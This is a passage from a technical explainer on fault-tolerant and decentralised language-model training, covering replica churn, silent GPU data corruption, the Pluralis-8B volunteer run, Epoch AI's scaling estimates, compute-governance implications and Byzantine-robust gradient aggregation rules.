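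In a full-scale test, removing a replica stalled the run for about three minutes, and bringing it back added another 100 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues traced half of the first delay to two problems and later found fixes for both. They expected the fixes to reduce the total stall to about three minutes, but had not repeated the test. Over an 18-minute cycle, the cluster would then train for 8 minutes at full strength and 7 minutes with 11 of its 12 replicas, for an efficiency of 80%. The same calculation with the measured delays gives about 72%.

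Tests of the effect on the model used only 256 GPUs, in runs of 500 billion tokens. The harshest setting removed three replicas for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. After the same number of tokens, the loss didn't differ noticeably from that of an undisturbed run. It fluctuated more while replicas were missing, but multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working reduced the fluctuation. Decoupled DiLoCo goes further, since its syncer can merge whichever learners have reported.

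### Bringing a newcomer up to date

A worker that joins or returns must first obtain the current weights, because starting with old ones can harm training. In ordinary data parallelism, all workers apply the same update to their own copies of the model. If a weight in one copy starts 0.5 too high, it stays 0.5 too high, and that worker keeps computing gradients for a slightly different model.

When workers send pseudo-gradients, a newcomer with old weights can cancel the whole group's progress. Suppose a shared weight is now 4.0, and nine up-to-date workers each lower it to 3.9 in a round. Each sends 4.0 − 3.9 = 0.1. A newcomer starts from an old value of 5.0 and lowers it to 4.9. If it subtracts 4.9 from the current shared weight, it sends 4.0 − 4.9 = −0.9, and the average of the ten is zero. If it subtracts 4.9 from its own starting value instead, it sends 0.1, which is merely stale.

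The last checkpoint may be out of date, so it is better to copy the state from a live peer, but the other replicas keep training during the copying. Salpekar and colleagues solve this by having the replicas compare step numbers before each step. If three replicas are about to begin step 100 and a fourth has only reached step 96, the fourth copies the state from the end of step 99 while the others compute their gradients, and then contributes a gradient of zero. It receives the same combined gradient as the others, applies it to the same weights and begins step 101 with them. If the run averages gradients, it must leave the zero out of the count, because dividing by four instead of three would shrink the update by a quarter.

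This works without a pause only if copying takes less time than a step, which lasts about 20 seconds in Meta's cluster. Copying over the internet takes much longer. For a model with 10 billion weights, the weights and AdamW's two running averages take up 120 GB at 32-bit precision, and sending them at 500 megabits per second takes 32 minutes.

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day training run in late 2024 that began with 4 nodes and grew to 14, each with eight GPUs. Thirty providers contributed machines, and nodes joined and left throughout. The nodes trained locally for about 38 minutes and then averaged their pseudo-gradients. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any node that had been silent for six seconds. If a node vanished during the averaging, the others repeated it without that node.

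The team tried letting new nodes download the state while training continued. Each newcomer skipped the current round and contributed zero at its end. Training remained stable, but the loss jumped slightly during the newcomers' first steps, so the team chose to pause all nodes during each download, which took 30 to 60 minutes. This was acceptable because new nodes arrived only every few days. A 45-minute pause takes up about 1% of the time if it happens every three days, but a quarter if it happens every three hours.

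Single departures caused little trouble, but when 4 of 12 nodes disappeared at once, training suffered and the team went back to a checkpoint. Jaghouar and colleagues report compute utilisation of 83% for nodes on three continents and 96% for nodes within the United States. These figures count only averaging as lost time (about 8 minutes for every 38 minutes of training in the global case), not the pauses for newcomers or the work lost by going back to a checkpoint.

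### Rerouting work around a crash

Leaving out a worker is harder in a pipeline, because every example on that worker's path must pass through its layers. The run can continue only if another worker holds the same layers, as in Pluralis-8B.

*Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of path as a flow problem. Each small batch travels through one worker per stage, and each worker has room for a limited number of batches. The delay of a link between two workers is defined as the average of their computing times plus the time to send the data between them. Minimising the total delay of all paths would be ideal, but it requires knowledge of the whole network. The workers instead try to lower the largest delay by exchanging connections with others in the same stage. In one example, they replace links that have delays of 3 and 8 with two that have delays of 6, which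 raises the total from 11 to 12 but lowers the largest delay from 8 to 6.

If a worker crashes on the forward pass, the previous worker gets no reply and sends its activations to another worker that holds the next stage. A crash on the backward pass takes more computation to recover from. SWARM, an earlier system, recomputes the whole path. In *Go With The Flow*, the nearest live worker before the crashed one sends its stored activations to a replacement, which recomputes only the missing stage. The backward pass then resumes from the gradient stored by the nearest live worker after the crashed one.

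Blagoev and colleagues compared the two systems with 18 simulated workers on five GPUs. The table gives the minutes per small batch when workers had different capacities.

| Chance of a worker leaving or rejoining per iteration | SWARM | *Go With The Flow* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| 10% | 4.53 | 2.45 |
| 20% | 5.36 | 3.47 |

At 10% churn, the new method took 46% less time than SWARM, although the results varied widely between iterations. That level of churn still more than doubled the new method's time per batch. With equal capacities and no churn, SWARM was slightly faster in this test, at 0.53 minutes against 0.58.

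The experiments also assume that the machines holding the training data never fail and that every stage keeps at least one live worker. If each of six stages has three workers, and each worker has a 10% chance of crashing in an iteration, some stage loses all three about once in 170 iterations, so checkpoints are still necessary. Blagoev and colleagues don't defend against workers that send false activations.

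### Wrong numbers from faulty chips

All these methods depend on detecting that a machine has stopped, so they miss a chip with silent data corruption, which keeps running.

The best measurement of its frequency comes from ByteDance, where Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*) monitored training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. That is one per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so counting crashes would have missed the other 15. The true number may be somewhat higher, because the monitoring system checked only a sample of some operations, and other tests found one more faulty GPU.

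The monitoring relies on checks that take little computation. When a GPU multiplies two matrices A and B, the row sums of the result must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B, which takes far less work to compute than repeating the multiplication. Training also computes some intermediate results twice to save memory, and the system compares the two versions. If a result looks suspicious, the GPU repeats the operation when idle to confirm the error. In production, the monitoring slowed training by 0.86%.

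Meta had similar problems when training on 32,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 of 678 interruptions to silent corruption or other numerical errors. Engineers traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Finding the cause of such errors took several hours to several days.

Testing machines beforehand catches only some of the faults. Lei and colleagues ran the manufacturer's tests on eight GPUs known to be faulty and detected two. These GPUs had passed a screening before they entered service, so their faults were harder to detect than average. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that standard tests missed more than 60%. Many errors appeared only in particular operations or for particular ranges of numbers. A quarter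 of the defects appeared before deployment, but 40% appeared only after about a year in service.

The effect of silent data corruption on training ranges from nothing visible to a ruined run, partly because some bits matter much more than others. Flipping the lowest bit of a 32-bit floating-point number changes it by about one part in ten million, while flipping a high exponent bit can change it by many orders of magnitude. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected simulated faults and found that the damage depended on the bit, the operation and the stage of computation. *TrainSDC* notes that the largest initial error is not necessarily the most harmful.

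Ma and colleagues found that errors on real faulty machines came in bursts separated by long periods of correct results. Zheng and colleagues describe ten training runs started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped in six of them, at different steps, and the other four looked normal. In other cases, a wrong count crashed a later, correct piece of code, and engineers searched for a software bug that didn't exist.

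Corruption also makes checkpoints unreliable, because a run may save the damaged weights and then restart from them. The corruption may not be noticeable in the loss. When Zheng and colleagues altered 10% of the values in a model's computations by 1% or 10%, the loss initially changed by less than 5%.

The most reliable way to find the faulty chip is to repeat the same training steps and check whether the results match bit for bit. Wan and colleagues arrange the machines in a grid and repeat the job on each row, then on each column. The faulty machine is where the failing row and the failing column cross. This assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the error recurs in both tests. Zheng and colleagues divide the cluster into two halves that process identical data, compare the results at the boundaries between pipeline stages and then search the suspicious group more closely. Their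 system has handled 40 incidents and reduced diagnosis time from days to under an hour.

Such comparisons require healthy machines to produce results that are identical to the last bit. ByteDance fixes the order of every addition to achieve this, since computers round after each one and a different order can give a slightly different sum. Zheng and colleagues found that changing the network layout altered the loss when the order was not fixed. A mixed pool of volunteers' GPUs can't meet this requirement because different types of GPU round differently.

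## A public run on consumer GPUs and what its overheads came to

Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion weights, on unequal GPUs connected by ordinary internet links, with machines constantly leaving. The run lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and used 500 billion tokens of educational web pages. Over the 40 days, outside contributors supplied 330 machines. More than half of these had an Nvidia RTX 4090 or 5090, cards sold mainly for games.

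For the first 5,000 of about 60,000 steps, only Pluralis's own machines took part. After that, about 60 contributors' machines could train at a time, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. These figures imply an average stay of about three and a half days and a departure about every 80 minutes, more than twice the rate of interruptions in the far larger Llama 3 run.

Agora, the system behind the run, split the model's 32 layers into seven stages. Pluralis ran the first stage on 8 machines and the last on 16. Each of the five middle stages ran on 4 Pluralis machines and about 12 from contributors.

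### Routing texts by measured speed

Small programs called trainers, which needed no GPU, moved texts through the stages. A trainer sent one text to a worker in the first stage, got the activations back, passed them to a worker in the second stage, and so on to the last. About 745 trainers ran at once so that workers in every stage usually had something to process.

Without compression, this would have been far too slow. A text of 4,096 tokens produces 5,120 numbers per token at each boundary between stages, or 671 megabits in total, which take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis cut the traffic a hundredfold by changing the model. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the design restricts all these outputs to the same few directions. For example, if every layer could add only multiples of the pair (3, 4), the sum would also be a multiple of (3,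 4), and a single number would be enough to convey both values. In Pluralis-8B, about 51 numbers per token, together with a fixed part that both sides already have, are enough to rebuild all 5,120 exactly. Unlike the compression that Obeidi and colleagues tested, this method loses no information in transfer, but it gives the layers less freedom in what they can compute.

A trainer divides texts among the workers in a stage according to their speed. It keeps a running total of time for each worker, sends each text to the worker with the lowest total, and adds the time the text should take at that worker's measured speed. If one worker handles two texts per second and another handles one, each text adds half a second to the first worker's total or a full second to the second's. After three texts, both totals are one second, and the faster worker has handled two of the three. The measured times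 include network time, so a fast GPU with a slow connection counts as a slow worker. If a worker fails to answer, the trainer stops using it for a while and tries another.

A new machine starts with a total equal to the highest in its stage. Pluralis adopted this rule after an earlier run, Node-0, in which new machines went to the front of the queue. Snewin describes in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* how slow machines that kept joining and leaving took work from fast ones and lowered the throughput of the whole run.

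On the backward pass, the trainer uses the same workers that processed the text on the forward pass, because the copies of a stage differ slightly and a gradient computed on one copy doesn't quite match activations from another. In a test with a model of 1 billion weights, letting the trainer choose any workers for the backward pass left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps than reusing the same ones.

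### Averaging weights instead of gradients

The copies differ because the workers never exchange gradients. Once the workers of a stage have together processed 2,048 texts, each updates its own copy using only the gradient from the texts it handled. To stop the copies from drifting apart, the workers average a different 5% of their weights every 20 steps. Each weight is therefore averaged once every 400 steps, or about every five and a half hours at the run's pace of roughly 50 seconds per step.

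A gradient is useful only for the step that produced it, but weights change slowly, so an average of them that arrives a minute or two late still helps. The exchange can therefore run in the background while the GPUs keep computing. To keep what it has learned in the meantime, a worker applies the late average as a correction. If it reported a weight of 2.0 and has lowered it to 1.9 by the time the average, 1.8, comes back, it adds the difference 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2 to its current value and gets 1.7. Copying the average would have set the weight to 1.8 and discarded the worker's own change.

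Each worker's weights counted toward the average in proportion to the number of texts it had processed. Only Pluralis's machines computed the averages, while contributors sent in their weights and received the result. If a contributor computing part of an average had dropped out halfway, that part would have stayed unaveraged for everyone in the stage.

Newcomers need special treatment, because they usually start from an old checkpoint. Agora brings them in over two phases:

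- For 400 steps, the newcomer receives the averages but contributes nothing to them and gets no texts. This is just long enough for every weight to be averaged once.
- For another 100 steps, it processes real texts to rebuild AdamW's running averages, which the workers don't exchange. Its weights still don't count. One of these running averages keeps 95% of its old value at each step, so after 100 steps only 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of the outdated value is left.

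Avraham and colleagues saw no significant jumps in loss or gradient size when newcomers' contributions began to count. Unlike INTELLECT-1, which paused every node for each download, Agora makes only the newcomer wait, though for much longer. At 50 seconds per step, the two phases last about seven hours, or 8% of an average stay of three and a half days.

A worker whose averaging fails in two of its last three rounds shuts itself down and has to rejoin through the same two phases. The rule also applies during those phases, so it removes machines with unreliable connections before their weights count. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once, which disturbed the training loss, but it recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention.

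### What the run cost in machine time

The run settled at about 170,000 tokens per second. Dividing this by the combined rated speed of its GPUs, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s), gives 4.2 tokens per TFLOP. Pluralis's dashboard, published during the run, listed 6.74 for its baseline, Llama 3 8B on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Avraham and colleagues put Agora's efficiency at 63% of the centralised figure. A pool like this would need about 1.6 times the rated computing power of a centralised cluster to train equally fast.

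Their measurements from a stable period between steps 20,000 and 30,000 show where GPUs were idle, but they don't break down the missing 37% by cause.

| Stage | Share of rated compute | GPU utilisation | Median wait for data | Median computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 87% | 19 ms | 293 ms |
| Five middle stages | 70% | 42–50% | 128–150 ms | 255–306 ms |
| Last | 20% | 81% | 23 ms | 501 ms |

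A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, which here was the last one. Pluralis could have added machines there, but expected that more copies of the stage would drift further apart and slow learning by more than the extra throughput would speed it up. Some of the idle time was spare capacity that Pluralis deliberately gave the middle stages so that the run wouldn't slow down when machines left.

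Repeated work probably explains another part. To save memory, Agora's workers discard intermediate results after the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so repeating the forward pass raises the total work from three units to four. This alone would reduce efficiency to 75% of that of a system that never recomputes. The baseline is also a different model on different GPUs. Pluralis-8B has roughly 7% more weights than Llama 3 8B and needs proportionally more arithmetic per token, which makes Agora look slightly less efficient than it is.

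The 63% covers Pluralis's own machines as well as volunteers'. Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, which supplied about 30% of the rated compute. It also ran a quarter of the machines in the middle stages. If those were about as powerful as the contributors' machines, Pluralis supplied close to half of the total rated compute.

Contributors made the exchange of weights much less regular. Averaging in the middle stages took up to eight times as long after they joined, and their machines often failed to finish within the 150-second limit. Nearly all weights still reached Pluralis's four averaging machines, but sending the results back failed more often, and a contributor commonly missed those from one machine. Slow uploads can't fully explain this, because the gaps between arriving pieces were rarely long enough to cause a timeout. Avraham and colleagues suspect brief connection failures,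 departures and delays in returning the results.

Averaging ran in the background, so these delays didn't hold up computation, but they let the copies drift apart. Even among Pluralis's own reliable machines, the copies moved apart slightly faster than their average moved forward, which suggests that averaging every 20 steps was not often enough. Pluralis's *Training Architecture* describes a later version of Agora that averages 5% of the weights every 5 steps.

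The new version also keeps the directory of active workers on Pluralis's servers. In Pluralis-8B, participants stored the directory, and lookups took nine to ten times as long once contributors had joined. Workers in the new version send activations directly to each other instead of through trainers. Pluralis's *What is Agora?* lists one run with the new design, a September 2026 test that trained Pluralis-13B on 62.4 billion tokens.

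### Latency and GPU power

The throughput of contributed machines followed latency, the time a message takes to travel to a machine and back, more closely than the rated power of their GPUs. It fell from 98 small batches per minute in the group with the lowest latency to 58 in the group with the highest. Machines with an L40S, a data-centre card rated at 362 TFLOP/s, processed an average of 108 batches per minute, more than the 95 processed by machines with the more powerful RTX PRO 6000, rated at 504 TFLOP/s. Bandwidth made almost no difference above the 200 megabits per second that Pluralis required for admission.

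The fall from 98 to 58 overstates the effect of latency, because the groups had different GPUs. Half the machines with latency under 20 milliseconds had an L40S, while none of those between 60 and 80 milliseconds did. The number of batches also depends on how many texts the trainers sent. In stages with spare capacity, a distant machine may have processed fewer texts because a closer one was free.

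Latency may matter less for larger models. Doubling the width of a model (the number of values it keeps per token) roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each layer but only doubles the activations that pass between stages. The GPU then spends longer computing on each text, so the same delay is a smaller share of the total time. The advantage shrinks if a larger model also needs more stages, because each text then has to pass between GPUs more times.

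### The effect on learning

The second kind of overhead, extra training, appears to have been small, but the evidence covers only part of the run. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a uniform cluster where no averaging failed, and its loss was slightly lower than that of Pluralis-8B, which ended at 2.41. The reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, less than half as many as the public run, so it can't show whether the gap later grew.

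The reference model used the same compressed design and sparse averaging, so the comparison measures only the harm from unequal machines, failed exchanges and churn. It excludes any harm from the compressed design and sparse averaging themselves, relative to a conventional model trained conventionally. In a shorter test with 1 billion weights, two ways of building the compressed model gave the same loss as a centralised run, but that run also used sparse averaging.

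Two more tests at this size were designed to find the point at which unequal or failing workers begin to harm learning. In the first, Avraham and colleagues slowed some workers' network connections until the fastest worker processed about ten times as many texts as the slowest. The loss generally stayed close to that of a run with equal workers, plausibly because of how the averages are weighted. A worker that processes a tenth as many texts makes noisier updates, but its weights also count only a tenth as much. All machines in this test had the same type of GPU, so it didn't cover differences in memory or number formats.

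Learning slowed when the team added 36 workers with a latency of 80 milliseconds. Some averaging rounds then took more than four and a half minutes, and seven of the new workers failed so often that they shut down. The loss returned to its earlier course as averaging sped up again.

In the second test, all workers were equally fast, but some failed to complete the averaging. Avraham and colleagues started with occasional failures, then used workers that failed in every round. Progress nearly stopped at a loss of about 3.1 while fewer than roughly 85% of the expected workers completed each round. After the last faulty worker was gone, the loss fell from 3.04 to 2.97 by the end of the test. In a stage of 16 workers, two absences leave 87.5% and three leave 81%, so a third can cross the threshold. The 85% figure comes from one training curve with a changing mix of faults, and could well differ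 for another model or averaging schedule. Still, the result led Pluralis to remove workers after two failures in three rounds instead of two in a row.

### A central gatekeeper

Strangers could join Pluralis-8B, but only through a central service called the Authorizer. It checked that a machine had at least 24 GB of GPU memory and a fast enough connection, that other participants could reach it, and that it ran an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software. The Authorizer then assigned the machine to the stage that most needed capacity. Each admitted machine received a signed credential, which it showed to other machines when connecting. Credentials expired after a short time, so Pluralis could exclude a participant by not renewing its credential.

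These checks confirm which program a machine runs, but not whether its numbers are right. A GPU with silent data corruption can pass all of them. The worker's software stops if it finds invalid values in a gradient, but it does not detect a wrong number of ordinary size. The rule about failed averaging rounds also depends on the worker's software shutting itself down, so it works against bad connections but not against sabotage. Snewin calls the same kind of software check in Node-0 "a weak form of verification" and proposes adding Byzantine-tolerant training and checks within each stage.

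Agora had no protection against hostile participants during the run, and Pluralis' *Overview* lists it as future work. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge 176 contributors, many of them unknown to the team, and describe no attack. The run's success is therefore good evidence that Agora can handle unreliable machines, but very little evidence that it can handle malicious ones.

### Epoch AI on the limits of growth

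The research organisation Epoch AI published *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) about five months before Pluralis-8B began. Epoch AI concluded that training the largest models over the internet is probably feasible, but that the groups attempting it are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

Its argument assumes that leading AI companies will keep training in data centres, because these are more efficient and the companies can afford them. Training over the internet would then remain the work of smaller organisations and volunteers.

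Epoch AI regards bandwidth as the hardest technical problem. Training a model with 671 billion weights using plain data parallelism and home uploads of 60 megabits per second would take about 5,000 years. Exchanging results less often and compressing them greatly shortens this time. INTELLECT-1 used only some of the available methods, exchanging 8-bit numbers every 100 steps. Epoch AI estimates that, without faster connections, using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model eight times as large, and that communicating during computation would double the size again. Larger models also need more text, so the compute for a run grows roughly with the square of the model's size, and a model 16 times as large would take about 256 times as much.

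The methods also make learning less efficient as workers are added. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one DiLoCo worker to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 workers gives a factor of 6, but the actual penalty could be much larger or smaller because the measurement covered only eight workers. Agora limits the number of copies by giving each worker only one stage, but Pluralis was already reluctant to go beyond 16 copies of a stage.

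Epoch AI believes that mixed hardware and problems of trust won't stop large runs either, but it gives little explanation. For mixed and unreliable hardware, it cites systems such as SWARM, and Pluralis-8B adds strong support, at least for about 60 screened machines at a time. The claim about trust is the weakest premise, because Epoch AI gives no comparable argument for it and Pluralis-8B, which had no defences against hostile workers, can't support it.

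That leaves the supply of compute. The largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less than the largest models of the time. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether such growth could last, Epoch AI considers how much hardware such projects might attract:

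- All the world's AI chips together equalled about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centres held less than 2% of them. Many of the rest may be idle at times, but a project could obtain only an unknown fraction.
- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. In 100 days, that would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the training of GPT-4 or Llama 3.
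- The Bitcoin network represents about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data centre that uses about a gigawatt, enough for a leading model at the time of writing.

Epoch AI infers from the protein-simulation and Bitcoin networks that internet training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, which would sustain the current growth for three to six years. Both comparisons are loose. Protein simulation differs from training, so its operation count can't be applied directly. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train models, and their owners buy them because the network pays for the work. A training network would need a comparable source of income to attract as much money.

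Pluralis-8B had more volunteers than it could coordinate well. Of the 612 computers that asked to join, 404 never got in, and nearly nine in ten rejected requests came while the run was full. Pluralis capped the number of participants because more machines per stage would have made averaging slower and less reliable.

The run still had far too few volunteers, however, to reach the scale Epoch AI has in mind. It performed 3.08 × 10²² operations in 40 days, or about 9 × 10¹⁵ per second. Epoch AI estimates that a leading data centre can sustain 3 × 10²⁰ per second, about 34,000 times as much. Even with ten times the computing power, the run would have been more than 3,000 times smaller than such a data centre. It also used only half as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had in 2024. The largest active network Epoch AI found, the one behind Covenant-72B, was about 300 times smaller than a leading data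 centre.

### Consequences for governance

Governments can regulate AI through the hardware needed to train it, an approach called compute governance. This is easiest when training takes place in a few large data centres. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet limits which models such rules can cover. If its forecast is right, regulators will still be able to cover the most powerful models, but the size of models that can be trained outside large data centres will keep growing.

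In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two developments that policy debates often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres, and a regulator can hold it responsible. In decentralised training, a community contributes the hardware and nobody is in charge, so a regulator may find no responsible party.

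They warn that more groups could develop capable models, that authorities could find it harder to detect large training runs, and that a network without a central operator might have no off switch. Rules that apply above a certain amount of compute are also harder to enforce if that compute is spread over several providers, none of which sees the whole run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) builds on this analysis and warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, large runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that regulations must be designed to detect and prevent illicit distributed training.

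Kryś and colleagues nevertheless expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because methods that reduce communication don't reduce computation, and large companies can adopt these methods too. Kryś and colleagues agree with Epoch AI on this point. They also asked for an estimate of how much compute a decentralised run could assemble, which Epoch AI's comparisons begin to provide.

Whether governments should intervene depends partly on that estimate. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good or bad. They argue that intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised AI stays well behind the leading models and society develops adequate defences. They also see benefits, since shared models could counter the concentration of power in a few companies, and owners of private data could help train a model without handing the data over.

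Pluralis-8B had many contributors, but it still had an operator whom a regulator could have held responsible. Avraham and colleagues want a system in which no single party holds all the weights, yet Pluralis had machines in every stage and so held the complete model. It could also have ended the run at any time by switching off the first stage or refusing to renew credentials. Pluralis's *Overview* sets a different goal for the future, which is that training should continue at a lower speed if a government cuts off access to cloud GPUs. The company's newer design doesn't yet make training less dependent on Pluralis, since workers now find each other through its servers.

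## Averaging rules that withstand bad gradients

The weighted average in Pluralis-8B did not limit how far one participant could move the result. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a calculation that limits the influence of f bad workers among n. The rules below assume a trustworthy server that receives each worker's gradient separately, as a list of d numbers for a model with d weights. The rules work the same way on pseudo-gradients.

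### One bad worker controls the average

Blanchard and colleagues proved that no fixed linear combination of gradients withstands even one bad worker. Suppose the server computes F = λ_1·g_1 + … + λ_n·g_n with fixed coefficients λ_i. The plain average sets each of them to 1/n. If worker n is bad and wants the result to be some vector U, it sends

g_n = (U − λ_1·g_1 − … − λ_(n−1)·g_(n−1)) / λ_n.

Substituting this into F gives exactly U. The attack fails only if λ_n is zero, and the server would have to know which worker is bad to set it to zero. An attacker who can't see the other gradients can't make the result exactly U, but can still send numbers large enough to outweigh the rest.

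Suppose seven workers each send a gradient for the same weight in a model. Five honest workers send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean is 1.04. Two bad workers each send −50. The mean of all seven is about −13.5, so the update moves the weight in the wrong direction, and 13 times as far as the honest mean would have moved it.

No averaging rule can help once half the workers are bad. If three workers send 1 and three send −50, the server receives the same six numbers whichever group is honest. Every rule with a guarantee therefore requires the number of bad workers, f, to be less than half the total, n (f < n/2), and some require a larger honest majority.

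### Clipping by norm

The simplest defence limits the length of each gradient. The length, or norm, ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Norm clipping shrinks every gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ, keeps its direction, and then averages:

F = (1/n)·Σ g_i·min(1, τ/‖g_i‖).

With τ = 1.2, the two values of −50 in the example become −1.2, and the average is (5.2 − 2.4)/7 = 0.40. The sign is right, but the update is less than half as large as it should be.

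Clipping every gradient to a length of at most τ limits the total contribution of f bad workers to fτ/n in an average over n workers. This limit can still be too weak when batches are small, because honest gradients are then mostly noise. Suppose each honest gradient has a length of 10, with a component of only 1 in the direction they share, and the rest largely cancels in the average. The threshold has to be about 10 to leave these gradients unclipped. Ten honest workers then add up to 10 in the shared direction, and one bad worker can cancel that by sending a vector of length 10 in the opposite direction.

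A fixed threshold also becomes too loose when honest gradients shrink or agree more closely. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (2024), which studies workers that average with their neighbours, points out that clipping with a constant threshold can't satisfy its definition of robustness, and that the threshold has to adapt to the inputs. Covenant-72B scaled submissions by their norms. Centred clipping, a variant of clipping, measures length from an earlier estimate instead of from zero.

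Clipping takes little compute because the server reads each gradient only once. It is most useful against accidents, such as a worker that sends gradients without undoing the loss scaling in FP16 training.

### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat every weight, or coordinate, separately. For coordinate k, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle one of the n values g_1k, …, g_nk. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops the b smallest and the b largest, and averages the remaining n − 2b:

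F_k = (g_(b+1)k + … + g_(n−b)k) / (n − 2b),

where the subscripts in brackets give the position after sorting.

In the example, the median is 1.0. With b = 2, the trimmed mean drops both values of −50 along with 1.1 and 1.2, and the remaining values, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, average about 0.97. Both results are slightly below the honest mean of 1.04 because both bad values are low, which shifts the middle of the list towards the lower honest values.

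The median tolerates any f < n/2 bad workers, and the trimmed mean tolerates any f ≤ b. Within these limits, each coordinate of the result lies between the smallest and largest honest values. If a bad value survives the trimming, at least one honest value lies on each side of it, because the other f − 1 bad workers can't fill all b dropped places on either side.

Yin and colleagues also worked out how close the trained weights come to the best ones if each worker holds N examples drawn from the same source. For strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), the error with the trimmed mean is of order

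(f/n)/√N + 1/√(nN),

leaving aside logarithms and the dependence on d. They proved that no algorithm can do better than this order. With 100 workers, ten of them bad, and 10,000 examples each, both terms equal 0.001. The second is the ordinary error from having only a million examples, so in this case the attackers roughly double the error.

The median adds a third term of order 1/N, here 0.0001, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. But it needs milder assumptions about extreme gradients and no estimate of f. For the trimmed mean, b must be at least f, and setting b too high throws away good data.

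In a 2018 test, Yin and colleagues divided a set of handwritten digits among 40 simulated workers and gave 5% of the workers wrong labels. A simple classifier's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the plain average, but was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The bad gradients were ordinary in size, so a check for extreme values would have missed them.

### Geometric median

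The geometric median treats each gradient as a single point in d dimensions. It is the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them:

F = the z that minimises ‖z − g_1‖ + … + ‖z − g_n‖.

Each gradient in effect pulls on z with the same strength, however far away it is. Moving a bad gradient from −50 to −50 million doesn't make it pull harder, and a minority can't outpull the majority. The mean instead minimises the total of the squared distances, so a gradient pulls harder on it the further away it is.

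A short calculation gives the guarantee. Let D be the distance from the honest mean to the geometric median, and let H be the sum of the honest gradients' distances from their mean. Moving from the honest mean to the geometric median raises the total distance to the n − f honest gradients by at least (n − f)D − 2H, and lowers the total distance to the bad ones by at most fD. The geometric median has the smallest total, so the rise can't exceed the fall. This gives

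D ≤ 2H/(n − 2f).

This bound doesn't depend on the bad values. In the example, H is 0.44 and n − 2f is 3, so the error is at most 0.29. In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 1.0 here, so the actual error is 0.04.

The geometric median has no general formula, so the server has to approach it step by step. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) describes the usual method, smoothed Weiszfeld iterations. Each step replaces z with a weighted average of the gradients, weighting each one by 1 divided by its distance from the current z. The smoothing prevents division by zero. In the example, z starts at the mean of −13.5, moves to −6.0, −2.0 and −0.2 in the first three steps, and then approaches 1.0. Each step takes about as much computation as one or two plain averages.

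### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues considered choosing the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Two bad workers can exploit this rule, though one can't. Suppose that, in the example, one bad worker sends −50 and the other sends −7.47. The second value is the mean of all seven values, and the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the rule selects it.

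Their solution, Krum, ignores distant gradients. The server gives each gradient a score,

s(i) = the sum of ‖g_i − g_j‖² over the n − f − 2 gradients g_j nearest to g_i,

and uses the gradient with the lowest score as the update. It requires n ≥ 2f + 3. In the original example, with both bad values at −50, each gradient's three nearest neighbours count:

| Value | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
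|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 (sent twice) | 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.03 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.09 |
| −50 (sent twice) | −50, 0.9, 1.0 | about 5,192 |

Krum picks 1.0. The two bad workers' gradients are identical, so the distance between them is zero. But each gradient's score uses the distances to its three nearest other gradients, so a bad gradient's score must also include distances to honest ones.

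In the original analysis of Krum, Blanchard and colleagues proved that its update points, on average, in a useful direction if the true gradient is longer than the typical noise in one worker's gradient multiplied by a factor η, which depends on n and f. With 100 workers, ten of them bad, η is about 21, so the noise must be less than a twentieth as long as the gradient. Halving the noise takes batches four times as large. The condition also fails wherever the true gradient is close to zero, so the convergence proof shows only that training reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat.

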